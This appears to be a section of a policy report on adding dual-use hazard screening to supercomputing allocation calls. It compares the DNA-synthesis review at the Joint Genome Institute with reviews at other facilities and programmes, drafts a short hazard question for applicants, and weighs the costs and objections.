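JGI also has a check that does not depend on what applicants write. According to Hillson, staff follow a protocol shared by gene-synthesis companies. They compare users' names with US government lists of restricted people and organisations, and they compare the ordered sequences with those of dangerous pathogens and toxins and with items on American and European export-control lists. JGI designed its software to detect worrying stretches of at least 200 DNA letters.

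JGI can compare the work with the approved plan before the product exists, which is the fifth condition for a working screen. According to Blaby and Cheng, JGI processes each user's sequences with its own software and returns the final designs for confirmation before it orders any fragments. If a team won approval to make enzymes for biofuel and then ordered the gene for a toxin, it would have to give JGI that gene's sequence, even if it had lied throughout its proposal, because JGI could not make the gene without it.

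Sequence screening also has gaps. In the test Diggans described, some suppliers' software missed AI-altered proteins. JGI also has little control over what users do with the DNA once they receive it.

This part of JGI's system carries over least well to computing. JGI makes the product for its users, whereas users of a supercomputing centre make their own on a machine the centre lends them. A trained model is a file of numbers, and there is no reference list for checking whether those numbers are dangerous. Staff could instead search the training data for viral genomes. That would flag the virus group's project, along with a lot of harmless vaccine research, but it would miss drug-design software or a program for factoring large numbers.

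Experts can test a finished model's capabilities, but a team could copy the file to another computer before anyone arranges the tests. Synthetic DNA is slower to produce. JGI has to order the fragments, wait for them, assemble them and send the result by courier, and it can stop at any stage.

### Two sets of questions on one form

The Department of Energy treats DNA and computing differently, and the difference is clearest in a programme that offers both. JGI and the Environmental Molecular Sciences Laboratory (EMSL), a research facility in Washington State, run a joint call for projects that need more than one facility. According to JGI (2026), outside reviewers score proposals on scientific merit (50 percent), relevance (20 percent), the team (15 percent) and the resources requested (15 percent). As in JGI's own calls, hazard is not a criterion.

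Applicants then fill in a separate appendix for each facility they want to use. The table compares two of the appendices in EMSL's *FY 2027 FICUS Research Program Full Proposal Template* (2025).

| | Synthetic DNA from JGI | Computing time at EMSL |
|---|---|---|
| Size of request | 100,000–500,000 base pairs | No upper limit, but applicants must justify the amount |
| Yes-or-no questions about hazards | Links to disease, parts of infectious agents or viruses, toxicity, use in a vaccine | None |
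| Written answers | Biosafety; biosecurity and containment; environmental impact; ethical, legal and societal issues | Computational method and software |
| Declaration | An explanation of every yes | A promise not to process sensitive data |

The biosecurity answer must cover measures to prevent both bioterrorism and accidental spread. A team that ordered a single set of viral genes would have to address all of this, while a team that wanted to analyse thousands of viral genomes by computer would only have to explain its software and promise not to use sensitive data. EMSL's examples of sensitive data are personal information and official documents.

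The difference is arguably reasonable, because synthetic DNA can end up in a living organism, which can escape. EMSL also gives computing time for analysing and storing data from experiments at its facility, so a project to train a large virus model would probably not qualify. Its machine supplies about 1.5 million node-hours a year, only slightly more than a model like Evo 2 would need on Frontier's much faster nodes.

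### JGI's joint calls with a supercomputing centre

That case is weaker for the calls that JGI ran with NERSC, the computing centre whose Perlmutter machine was later used to help train GenSLMs. The calls awarded supercomputer time for biology, and JGI, which helped make the awards, already had a hazard review. JGI's *Inaugural Collaborative Science Call Yields Six Proposals Melding Genomics, Supercomputing* reports the first results.

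In the call for 2019, JGI offered up to 2 million CPU hours on the Cori supercomputer, or about 62,500 node-hours if a CPU hour means one core for one hour. It encouraged projects that used machine learning to classify genetic sequences and predict what genes do. In the 2017 call, JGI had suggested comparing many genomes at once and finding viral sequences in environmental samples.

In both years, experts in microbial genomics and supercomputing reviewed proposals for feasibility, scientific excellence and relevance to the Department of Energy's missions. Neither call mentions a hazard review or a statement of broader implications. The guidelines for JGI's review cover only its DNA synthesis programme, so that review almost certainly did not apply to these projects. JGI now describes the joint call in the past tense.

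Nothing suggests that any of these projects was dangerous, and their focus on energy and the environment makes danger unlikely. But JGI already had the reviewers and software, and a computational applicant could have answered its seven questions in a few minutes. It had designed the review for engineered organisms that might escape or be released, and these projects did not make organisms.

### Safety checks at X-ray and neutron facilities

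Large X-ray and neutron sources also allocate scarce time on their instruments, called beamlines, by peer review and then check each experiment for hazards. Visiting scientists usually use a beamline for a few hours or days. At the Advanced Photon Source, an X-ray facility at Argonne, a team awarded time must submit a safety form describing its materials, equipment and hazards, and cannot start until staff approve the experiment.

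In the joint programme with JGI, applicants for a neutron beamline at Oak Ridge give EMSL the molecular formula and quantity of each component in their samples, and each sample's form, such as powder, liquid or gas. Safety staff can respond by requiring a sealed container or a smaller quantity, or by refusing the sample. They can also inspect what the team has brought. There seem to be no published counts of the experiments that such checks have changed or stopped.

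The check takes little effort because the dangers are familiar and most experiments are routine. It also happens shortly before the experiment, when the team knows exactly what it will do. A computing centre could adopt similar timing, since an INCITE proposal may describe calculations more than a year away.

Beamline safety staff mainly protect people and equipment at the facility. A purified piece of a virus may be safe to handle, but the structure that the X-rays reveal may help someone design a more dangerous version. The safety form would describe the sample correctly but would not cover how the result might be used. In computing, the input data takes the place of the sample, and a file of viral genomes poses no physical danger to staff. A computing centre that adopted this kind of check would therefore have to redirect it from on-site safety to harm elsewhere.

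### Stanford's Ethics and Society Review

Stanford University's Ethics and Society Review covers research that may have no physical product. It began with a large grant programme for AI research at the university. Applicants describe the risks their project poses to society and commit to ways of reducing them. After the grant programme has chosen proposals on merit, a panel of faculty from several disciplines reads the statements and discusses them with the researchers where necessary. Researchers do not receive the money until they have completed the process.

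Michael Bernstein and colleagues, who created the review, evaluated its first year in a 2021 paper. Of the researchers who took part in the evaluation, 58 percent said the review had influenced their project's design, and all were willing to go through it again. Because the group was small, the margin of error around the 58 percent figure extends from 37 to 77 percent. The researchers were also reporting on their own behaviour to colleagues whose approval they might need for their next grant.

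Dual use was among the panel's most common concerns, along with harm to minority groups, unrepresentative data and failure to involve the people a project would affect. This is encouraging for a computing programme, because the panel raised the risk of misuse when reviewing plans for AI research. But "dual use" in AI research can mean military use or surveillance as well as help with a weapon, so the result doesn't show that the panel would recognise a dangerous biological model.

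Like Stanford's grant programme, a computing programme can delay an award until the applicants have answered the panel's questions. This process would do little against an applicant who was hiding a hazard, because Stanford's panel has no equivalent of JGI's sequence screening to check applicants' statements.

Written statements may also be weaker evidence of deliberation than they were in 2021. JGI calls its broader-implications statements "proof of consideration and deliberation", but a language model can now write a thoughtful page about biosecurity for an applicant in seconds. In its current joint call with EMSL, JGI discourages applicants from using AI to write significant portions of their proposals. A conversation with a panel is harder to delegate, though it takes everyone more time. Stanford can hold one between colleagues at the same university, but INCITE would have to arrange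 it with applicants from any country.

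## Proposals to add dual-use criteria to computing calls

There seems to be no published proposal to add a dual-use criterion to the calls of INCITE, ACCESS or EuroHPC JU. The closest are two plans for a US national AI computing service, which recommended ethics checks on requests for computing time, and a brief recommendation in a paper on biological AI tools. Other authors have proposed hazard checks for laboratory research, AI tools or biological data, and a computing programme could adapt some of them.

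### Proposals about computing time

*Building a National AI Research Resource* (Ho, King and colleagues, 2021), from Stanford University, proposes a "National Research Cloud" that would give academic AI researchers computing time and government data. Every eligible researcher would get a basic amount of computing without project review. Anyone who wanted more computing or restricted data would have to submit an ethics impact statement describing the project's possible harms and how the team would reduce them. Outside experts reviewing the larger requests would weigh this statement along with the rest of the application.

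Ho and colleagues discussed harms including disinformation, damage to jobs, bias and inequality. They proposed a complaints process for research that nobody had reviewed in advance. A federal agency or an outside party could submit evidence that a project was unethical and ask the service to withdraw the team's access.

Congress set up a task force to plan the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR). The NAIRR Task Force's *Strengthening and Democratizing the U.S. Artificial Intelligence Innovation Ecosystem* (2023) recommended stricter review for larger requests. Staff would approve requests worth about $1,000 within two weeks, and panels would meet every quarter to review larger ones. NAIRR would also develop criteria for judging proposals "from a privacy, civil rights, and civil liberties perspective".

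An Ethics Advisory Board of six to eight people would help write those criteria, evaluate how researchers used the machines and handle complaints. The board would be required to meet only twice a year, so it could hardly read every large request before the quarterly panels made their decisions.

The task force also adopted the "Five Safes", a framework for protecting sensitive data. Two of its steps are approving each project and controlling what leaves the system. The task force described these as ways to prevent the disclosure of confidential data, though in principle they could also catch a dangerous model. The hypothetical virus group would probably pass, because it trains its model on published virus data, which raises no obvious privacy or civil liberties problem.

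Moulange and colleagues came closest to proposing a dual-use condition on computing time. They suggested that governments could offer free computing for research on preventing and responding to pandemics, but only to teams that follow responsible practices, as an incentive to adopt practices such as not publishing a model's parameters until someone has tested it for dangerous capabilities. They did not include this idea among the seven measures they considered most promising.

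### Proposals that a computing programme would have to adapt

*Mitigating Risks from Dual-Use Research* (2023), a response by the think tank Institute for Progress to a White House request for comments, called for a shared online platform that universities' biosafety committees would use to assess risk. The platform would include a questionnaire modelled on the Netherlands Biosecurity Office's Dual-Use Quickscan. The institute wanted institutions, not principal investigators, to be responsible for identifying dual-use research, and wanted oversight to cover computational work.

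Rivera (2025), writing for the research consortium EBRC in *Risk Mitigation for Biological Design Tools*, recommended that the White House add a narrow definition of computational pathogen research to its 2024 policy on dual-use research. A project that met the definition would need a review before the government funded it. In July 2026, the White House instead replaced the policy with one that exempts most purely computational work.

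*Know Your Scientist* (Feldman, Feldman and Anton, 2026) proposes the most detailed checks on users. It adapts the "know your customer" rules that require banks to verify who their customers are and watch for suspicious transactions. A researcher who wanted to use a biological AI tool would apply through a university or other research institution, which would vouch for the person and the purpose. The tool's host would then screen the designs the tool produced and look for behaviour that did not match the stated purpose. For example, a person would investigate if someone studying mitochondrial genomes kept generating sequences that resembled influenza proteins.

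A computing centre could ask institutions to vouch for projects, but it would find the other measures used by hosts of protein-design tools harder to copy. This is because those hosts see every sequence their tools generate, while a computing centre mostly sees which programs are running and how large their files are getting.

*Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) proposed controlling the data used to train biological models. It sorts data into five levels, from 0 to 4, by how much the data might help a model acquire dangerous abilities. Most biological data would be at level 0 and stay unrestricted. The genomes of viruses that infect animals or plants would be at level 1. Laboratory measurements of how changes to a human virus affect its spread, severity or ability to escape immunity would be at level 3 or 4.

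Several speakers at the National Academies workshop wanted someone to assess risks well before publication. Michael Imperiale of the University of Michigan, a former member of the US government's biosecurity advisory board, called the publication stage "way too late". Jim Brase said that the Department of Energy's Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory was extending its dual-use reviews to computational research but lacked the tools and policies to make consistent decisions about releasing data and models.

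| Proposal | Written for | Possible use in a computing call |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | Large requests to a national AI computing service | Statement of harms, weighed with the rest of the application |
| NAIRR Task Force | Requests to the same kind of service | Ethics board that could also write dual-use criteria |
| Moulange and colleagues | Public computing for pandemic research | Conditions on an award |
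| Institute for Progress | University biosafety committees | Questionnaire shared by several programmes |
| Rivera | Federally funded research | Definition that triggers a specialist review |
| Feldman and colleagues | Hosts of biological AI tools | Institution vouches for the project; staff check its use |
| Bloomfield and colleagues | Holders of new pathogen data | Objective wording for a question about training data |

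### What each design would repair

Under these proposals, a computing programme could score hazard as one of its merit criteria, ask about hazard on the application form, refer some applications to a specialist hazard review, or attach conditions to awards. Each change would fix a different part of the review.

| Design | Condition it would mainly repair | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Scored merit criterion | The reviewer reports the hazard | Excellent science can outweigh the hazard |
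| Hazard question | The proposal reveals the hazard | Applicants can answer wrongly |
| Specialist hazard review | A reviewer recognises the hazard and someone acts | Specialists see only the proposals that reach them |
| Conditions on an award | The work run matches the work approved | Someone has to check compliance |

Combining designs would stop more hazardous projects than perfecting one. In the earlier illustration, each of the five conditions held for 80 percent of hazardous projects, and the review stopped 33 percent of them. If a hazard question raised the disclosure rate to 95 percent, the review would stop 39 percent. If specialists also raised the rates for recognition and action to 95 percent, it would stop 55 percent (0.8² × 0.95³).

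### Scoring hazard as a merit criterion

A scored dual-use criterion would be the easiest change. Reviewers already fill in a form, so the programme would need no new staff and would lose little time. The criterion would also let reviewers record a concern without marking down the scientific merit of the proposal.

If the programme adds up the marks, a high score for science could offset a low one for safety. Suppose EuroHPC JU gave each proposal a fourth mark, for safety, from 0 for a severe hazard to 5 for no apparent hazard. Its 2024 AI call required 10 points out of 15, so the equivalent pass mark would be 13.3 out of 20. The virus model in the earlier example received 12.5 points for its science, so it would pass with 13.5 even if the experts gave it only 1 for safety.

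The same change would help weak proposals that pose no danger. A climate project with three marks of 3 has 9 points and fails today. With a 5 for safety, it would have 14 points and pass, half a point ahead of the virus model.

EuroHPC JU could prevent the first result by requiring a score of at least 3 for safety, as it does for its other criteria. But the same two experts, chosen for their scientific knowledge, would apply the criterion, and they could only reject a project, not ask for changes. A vaccine project might lose its computing time because of a plan to publish too much, which the applicants would have changed if asked.

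With a pass-or-refer gate, the programme does not count hazard in a proposal's total score. A proposal with a listed hazard goes to specialists whether its science earned 9 points or 15, and it cannot receive computing time until they have finished their review. The specialists may still decide that the benefits justify the risk, as dual-use reviewers often do, but they make that judgement openly and can ask for changes first. If hazard were included in the total, it would be traded against merit automatically, using weights that nobody chose with that project in mind.

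Ho and colleagues' ethics statement has a milder version of the same weakness. They wanted reviewers to treat it as only one part of the application, so a panel could read an alarming statement and still favor the project for its scientific merit.

### A short hazard question

A hazard question would draw out information that applicants now have no reason to give. It could read as follows:

*Whatever its purpose, could your project produce a model, dataset, program or result that does any of the following? Answer yes, no or unsure to each.*

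- *Predicts or designs changes that would make a virus, microbe or toxin more harmful, help it spread or infect new hosts, or help it escape immunity, treatment or detection.*
- *Proposes new chemicals and estimates how poisonous they are to people.*
- *Finds weaknesses in software or encryption that other people rely on.*

*Will you use laboratory measurements of how mutations change the behaviour of a virus that infects people or animals?*

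*If you answered yes or unsure to anything, state in no more than 100 words what you will release, to whom and when. Do not explain how anyone could misuse it.*

The item on biology adapts the list of outcomes in the U.S. government's July 2026 policy, which covers research that uses an actual biological agent. The words "predicts or designs" extend the item to models, which the Joint Genome Institute's seven questions also did not cover. The items on chemicals and computer security cover the drug-design software and the factoring project. No item covers nuclear weapons, because Oak Ridge and some other centres already ban work on them.

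A common objection to such questions is that nobody can define the hazard clearly. The July 2026 policy has drawn this complaint even though it lists outcomes. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who favours stricter controls on risky pathogen research, said that officials could apply the policy in ways that range "from too permissive to too restrictive" (Reardon, 2026, *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*).

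Asking about specific abilities is less vague than asking about "potential for misuse", but some cases would remain doubtful. Almost any model of viral evolution predicts immune escape to some degree, and a team cannot know how well its model will work before training it. The Institute for Progress suggested numerical thresholds for laboratory work, such as how tightly an influenza virus binds to its target on a cell. Biologists could perhaps set similar thresholds for the accuracy of a model's predictions. Until they do, "unsure" is a useful answer that staff can follow up by telephone.

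The question about data is more objective, because a team knows which datasets it plans to use. This question is based on the upper levels of Bloomfield and colleagues' scheme. They caution that their examples are preliminary and that several models already predict viral fitness from genetic sequences alone. A programme that asked only about laboratory measurements would miss such models, so the question about abilities is still needed.

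Applicants might also tick "no" out of habit, as people do with most declarations. The two kinds of question help because staff can compare the answers with the rest of the form. If a team says its model will not predict immune escape but lists a dataset of immune-escape measurements, someone should ask why. A language model could make this comparison for every request.

Random audits would add some deterrence. A computing programme with 1,000 applicants could probably check about 50, so an applicant who answered falsely would have a one in twenty chance of being audited, compared with up to one in four under the July 2026 policy. A one in twenty chance is too low to stop applicants who are determined to lie, but it might get careless ones to read the question.

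The Institute for Progress would not leave the answer to the principal investigator, so a programme following its advice could ask the applicant's institution to countersign. Feldman and colleagues would go further and refuse endorsements from an institution that repeatedly vouched for people who misused their access. Countersigning would slow down small requests, though, and a busy research office might sign whatever the investigator had written.

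Another worry is that the programme would collect a file of dangerous ideas. Ho and colleagues expected a national research cloud to attract attackers who wanted to steal data and research results. The NAIRR Task Force wanted a public registry of each project's methods, data and expected results, with delivery dates. Someone looking for a list of dangerous virus variants could use such a registry to find out when a project was due to produce one.

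For this reason, the draft asks applicants to describe what they will release and tells them not to explain how to misuse it. The programme could store the answers separately from the proposal, show them only to the people who handle referrals, and leave them out of public registries and written reviews. These precautions would not remove the danger entirely, because a list of every project that answered "yes" would interest an attacker.

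The question should appear on every form, including those for the smallest requests, because the size of a request is a poor guide to its risk. According to Rivera's figures, AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structures of proteins and other molecules, took 1.38 × 10²³ operations to train. RFdiffusion, which designs new proteins and may be more open to misuse, took only 2.14 × 10²⁰, or about 130 node-hours on Frontier by the conversion used earlier. An applicant could get that much computing from ACCESS by submitting an abstract.

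### Two applications

The virus group would answer "yes" to the item on biology, because its model predicts how mutations help a virus infect human cells and escape immunity. The stated purpose of helping vaccine developers would not change that answer. If the published data it uses include laboratory measurements, it would answer "yes" to the question about data as well. It would then write something like this:

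*We will publish the trained model and predictions for all variants in a public repository in year two, for use by vaccine developers and other researchers.*

This takes the group about five minutes and brings together facts that the original proposal split between the scientific case and the data storage section. A staff member with no training in biology could see that the proposal needs a specialist.

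Now suppose a climate team asks for the same amount of computing time to simulate how rainfall over West Africa will change by 2060. It will publish its code and all its results. The team answers "no" four times in less than a minute, and its application goes ahead as before. If 1,000 such teams applied, answering would take them less than 17 hours in total.

The climate team's release plan is as open as the virus group's. A vague question about whether anyone could misuse the results might have made a conscientious climate scientist hesitate, since a hostile government could in theory use drought forecasts to plan its policy. Because the wording is specific, the team does not have to think up remote dangers.

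Two of the earlier cases would be harder. The drug-design company would have to answer "yes" to the item on chemicals, but so would many drug developers, because they routinely predict whether a new medicine will be toxic. A programme that received many such requests would probably need a quick way to clear them. The developers of a general model of DNA might honestly answer "unsure", and their list of training data would then matter more.

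### Referring proposals to specialists

A "yes" answer is useful only if someone qualified reads it. INCITE could keep a small group of specialists in biosecurity, chemical weapons and computer security, and send them every proposal with a "yes" or "unsure" answer, as well as any that a merit reviewer flags. The specialists would need authority to clear a proposal, require changes or recommend refusal, and INCITE's awards committee would have to wait for their advice.

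The obvious objection is the extra work and delay. If INCITE followed the Joint Genome Institute and considered only likely winners for specialist review, it would have about 75 proposals a year to screen. If one in twenty needed a referral, specialists would see about four. Three readers spending two hours each on every referral would take 24 hours a year in total. ACCESS handles nearly 1,200 requests a year, so the same assumptions give 60 referrals and 360 hours. Nobody knows what share of applicants would answer "yes", and the earlier arithmetic on false flags suggests that most of those who did would have harmless projects.

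Several programmes could share one group of specialists, much as the Institute for Progress wanted universities to share a platform. A shared group would see more cases and learn faster than a group that handled four a year. The hazard review would mainly delay the referred teams, and a programme with a long merit review could run both reviews at the same time.

Urgent research needs faster review. The U.S. government allows senior officials to request an expedited federal review when research responds directly to a declared health or agricultural emergency and is necessary for an effective response. A computing programme could copy that rule for a future version of the COVID-19 consortium. Specialists would review the few risky proposals within a day or two, and the rest would get supercomputer time immediately.

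Critics also fear that a government programme would use such a review to discourage research that officials dislike. Ho and colleagues warned that ethics reviews with vague standards could raise free-speech concerns and become politically driven, with the standards changing from one administration to the next. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University told Reardon that she thought the people who wrote the July 2026 policy intended "to put a chill on all kinds of research" related to infectious disease.

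This objection is harder to answer than the one about cost. A programme could publish its list of hazards, give applicants written reasons and let them appeal to people who had no part in the decision. Ho and colleagues wanted ethics staff to be independent of other federal agencies. A programme could also report each year how many proposals it referred in each field and the outcomes, so that outsiders could see whether virologists were losing time needlessly. But the Department of Energy would still pay for INCITE and could change the list. Some scientists would also avoid a referral by choosing a safer virus or leaving out useful data, and the annual reports would not include projects they never proposed.

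Reviewers' biases can also affect referrals. Two specialists might react differently to the same model, or one might be more suspicious of an unfamiliar university. The question at least makes it harder for a rival to trigger a referral for the wrong reason, because most referrals would follow from the applicant's own answers.

Finding the specialists could be difficult. Brase told the National Academies workshop that government funders may lack the expertise or motivation to act as gatekeepers on their own. Girish Patangay of the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative, which funds and builds biological models, thought researchers were better placed than funders to assess their own work. Imperiale agreed that researchers know their work best but said they often don't know the risks. He admitted that he had never heard of the Biological Weapons Convention until he joined the advisory board. A useful review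 would therefore have the specialists talk with the applicants.

### Conditions on an award

The specialists would probably not want to stop the virus group, because its model could help vaccine developers and most of the danger comes from the plan to publish everything. The specialists could recommend an award on condition that the group tests the finished model for dangerous abilities before releasing it, shares the full list of variants only with health authorities and vaccine developers, and asks permission before adding another virus.

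Programmes already have ways to enforce dual-use conditions. ACCESS could check them before it releases the second half of a project's credits, and INCITE could check them at its yearly renewals. Each programme would have to name someone to make these checks. EuroHPC JU's 2024 call did not name anyone to check the promise about military use.

Some conditions would conflict with the programmes' own rules. ACCESS, for example, would have to waive its publication requirement for a group it had told to withhold results. Withholding a model also hinders science. Rivera recalls the protest in 2024 when *Nature* published AlphaFold 3 without its code. Scientists complained that even the journal's reviewers could not examine the code properly, and that researchers would waste time building their own copies.

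A university group may also be unable to afford controlled access. It would need servers on which users could run the model without downloading it, and someone to decide which users to approve. Rivera thinks such controls would do more harm than good for current biological tools, but wants the Department of Energy's laboratories to build the infrastructure for riskier models that may come soon. An INCITE award could then include hosting for the finished model, which would make the condition easier to accept.

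Bloomfield and colleagues suggest a stricter arrangement for the most hazardous data. Researchers would bring their code to a secure computing environment, train the model there and leave without a copy of its parameters. This would prevent a team from copying the model to another machine before anyone tests it. Existing environments of this kind mostly serve health research and were not built for large training runs, so a supercomputing centre would have to set aside part of its machine, which very few projects would justify.

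Any of these conditions could drive a team to a commercial cloud provider, though small projects could move more easily than large ones. The earlier figures for RoseTTAFold imply a 2023 rental price of roughly $45 for the equivalent of a Frontier node-hour. At this price, a virus model the size of GenSLMs would cost about $45,000, which a well-funded group could pay. The 800,000 node-hours that the hypothetical group wants each year would cost about $36 million. Newer chips do the same work for less money, but most university groups could not afford even a tenth of that sum.

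Conditions would therefore work better on large projects than on small ones. Well-meaning scientists are unlikely to give up free computing time because of a short form, though some might leave if the programme restricted what they could publish. A team that left would also lose specialist advice, so imposing harsh conditions too readily could make the outcome worse. Feldman and colleagues want hosts of AI tools to share lists of users who have lost access for misuse. Computing programmes could do the same for teams that broke their conditions, but the list would not have much effect unless a commercial provider joined.

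### The case for leaving the calls unchanged

Opponents of adding dual-use criteria to the calls argue that an application for computing time is the wrong place to deal with the misuse of computational research. They do not generally deny that such misuse is possible.

Ho and colleagues make part of this case, although they support ethics statements for large requests. When researchers first ask for computing time, they say, the work may be so varied and at such an early stage that a reviewer has little to assess. Many important decisions come later, when the team chooses its data and sees what the model can do. Reviewing every request would also take a lot of administrative work. They suggest that research teams could include an ethicist who follows the project throughout and can raise problems as they appear.

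Some developers of protein-design tools share Lynda Stuart's view that a design becomes a concern only once someone makes it. Rivera reports that several of them pointed out at a January 2025 workshop that scientists have to make and test many designs before finding one that works. On this view, the best place for a check is the company that makes the DNA.

US policy has moved towards controls on DNA synthesis. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026) describes a White House policy of 5 November 2026 under which anyone with federal life-science funding must buy synthetic DNA from certified suppliers, who must verify both the customer and the sequence. The policy places duties on suppliers and their customers, and not necessarily on the developers of biological AI tools. An INCITE manager could reasonably argue that an allocations programme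 should not add a requirement that the government considered and left out twice in one year.

Bloomfield and colleagues think that controls on data may be among the most effective measures because computing is so widely available. If so, a limited biosecurity budget should go toward protecting a few dangerous datasets before screening thousands of applications for computing time, nearly all of them harmless.

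The argument about DNA suppliers has weaknesses. Rivera accepts that a design has to become a physical object to cause harm, but expects better tools to reduce the testing needed, and would rather catch a threat while it is still a design. Before their developers updated them, several popular programs for screening DNA orders missed more than 10 percent of dangerous sequences that AI had redesigned. DNA screening also would not catch a recipe for a nerve agent or a faster way to break encryption.

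The objections about early-stage work and administrative cost apply mainly to a full review of every request. They are much weaker against a question that most applicants can answer in a minute, provided the team must answer it again when its plans change. The political objection also applies to a short form, because a future administration could lengthen the list.

How useful a dual-use question would be also depends on what a programme's users compute and how much its reviewers already see. Nearly all applicants to the National Center for Atmospheric Research would always answer "no", so it could reasonably leave its call unchanged. ACCESS, which often sees only an abstract, would learn more from the question than any programme that already reads full proposals.
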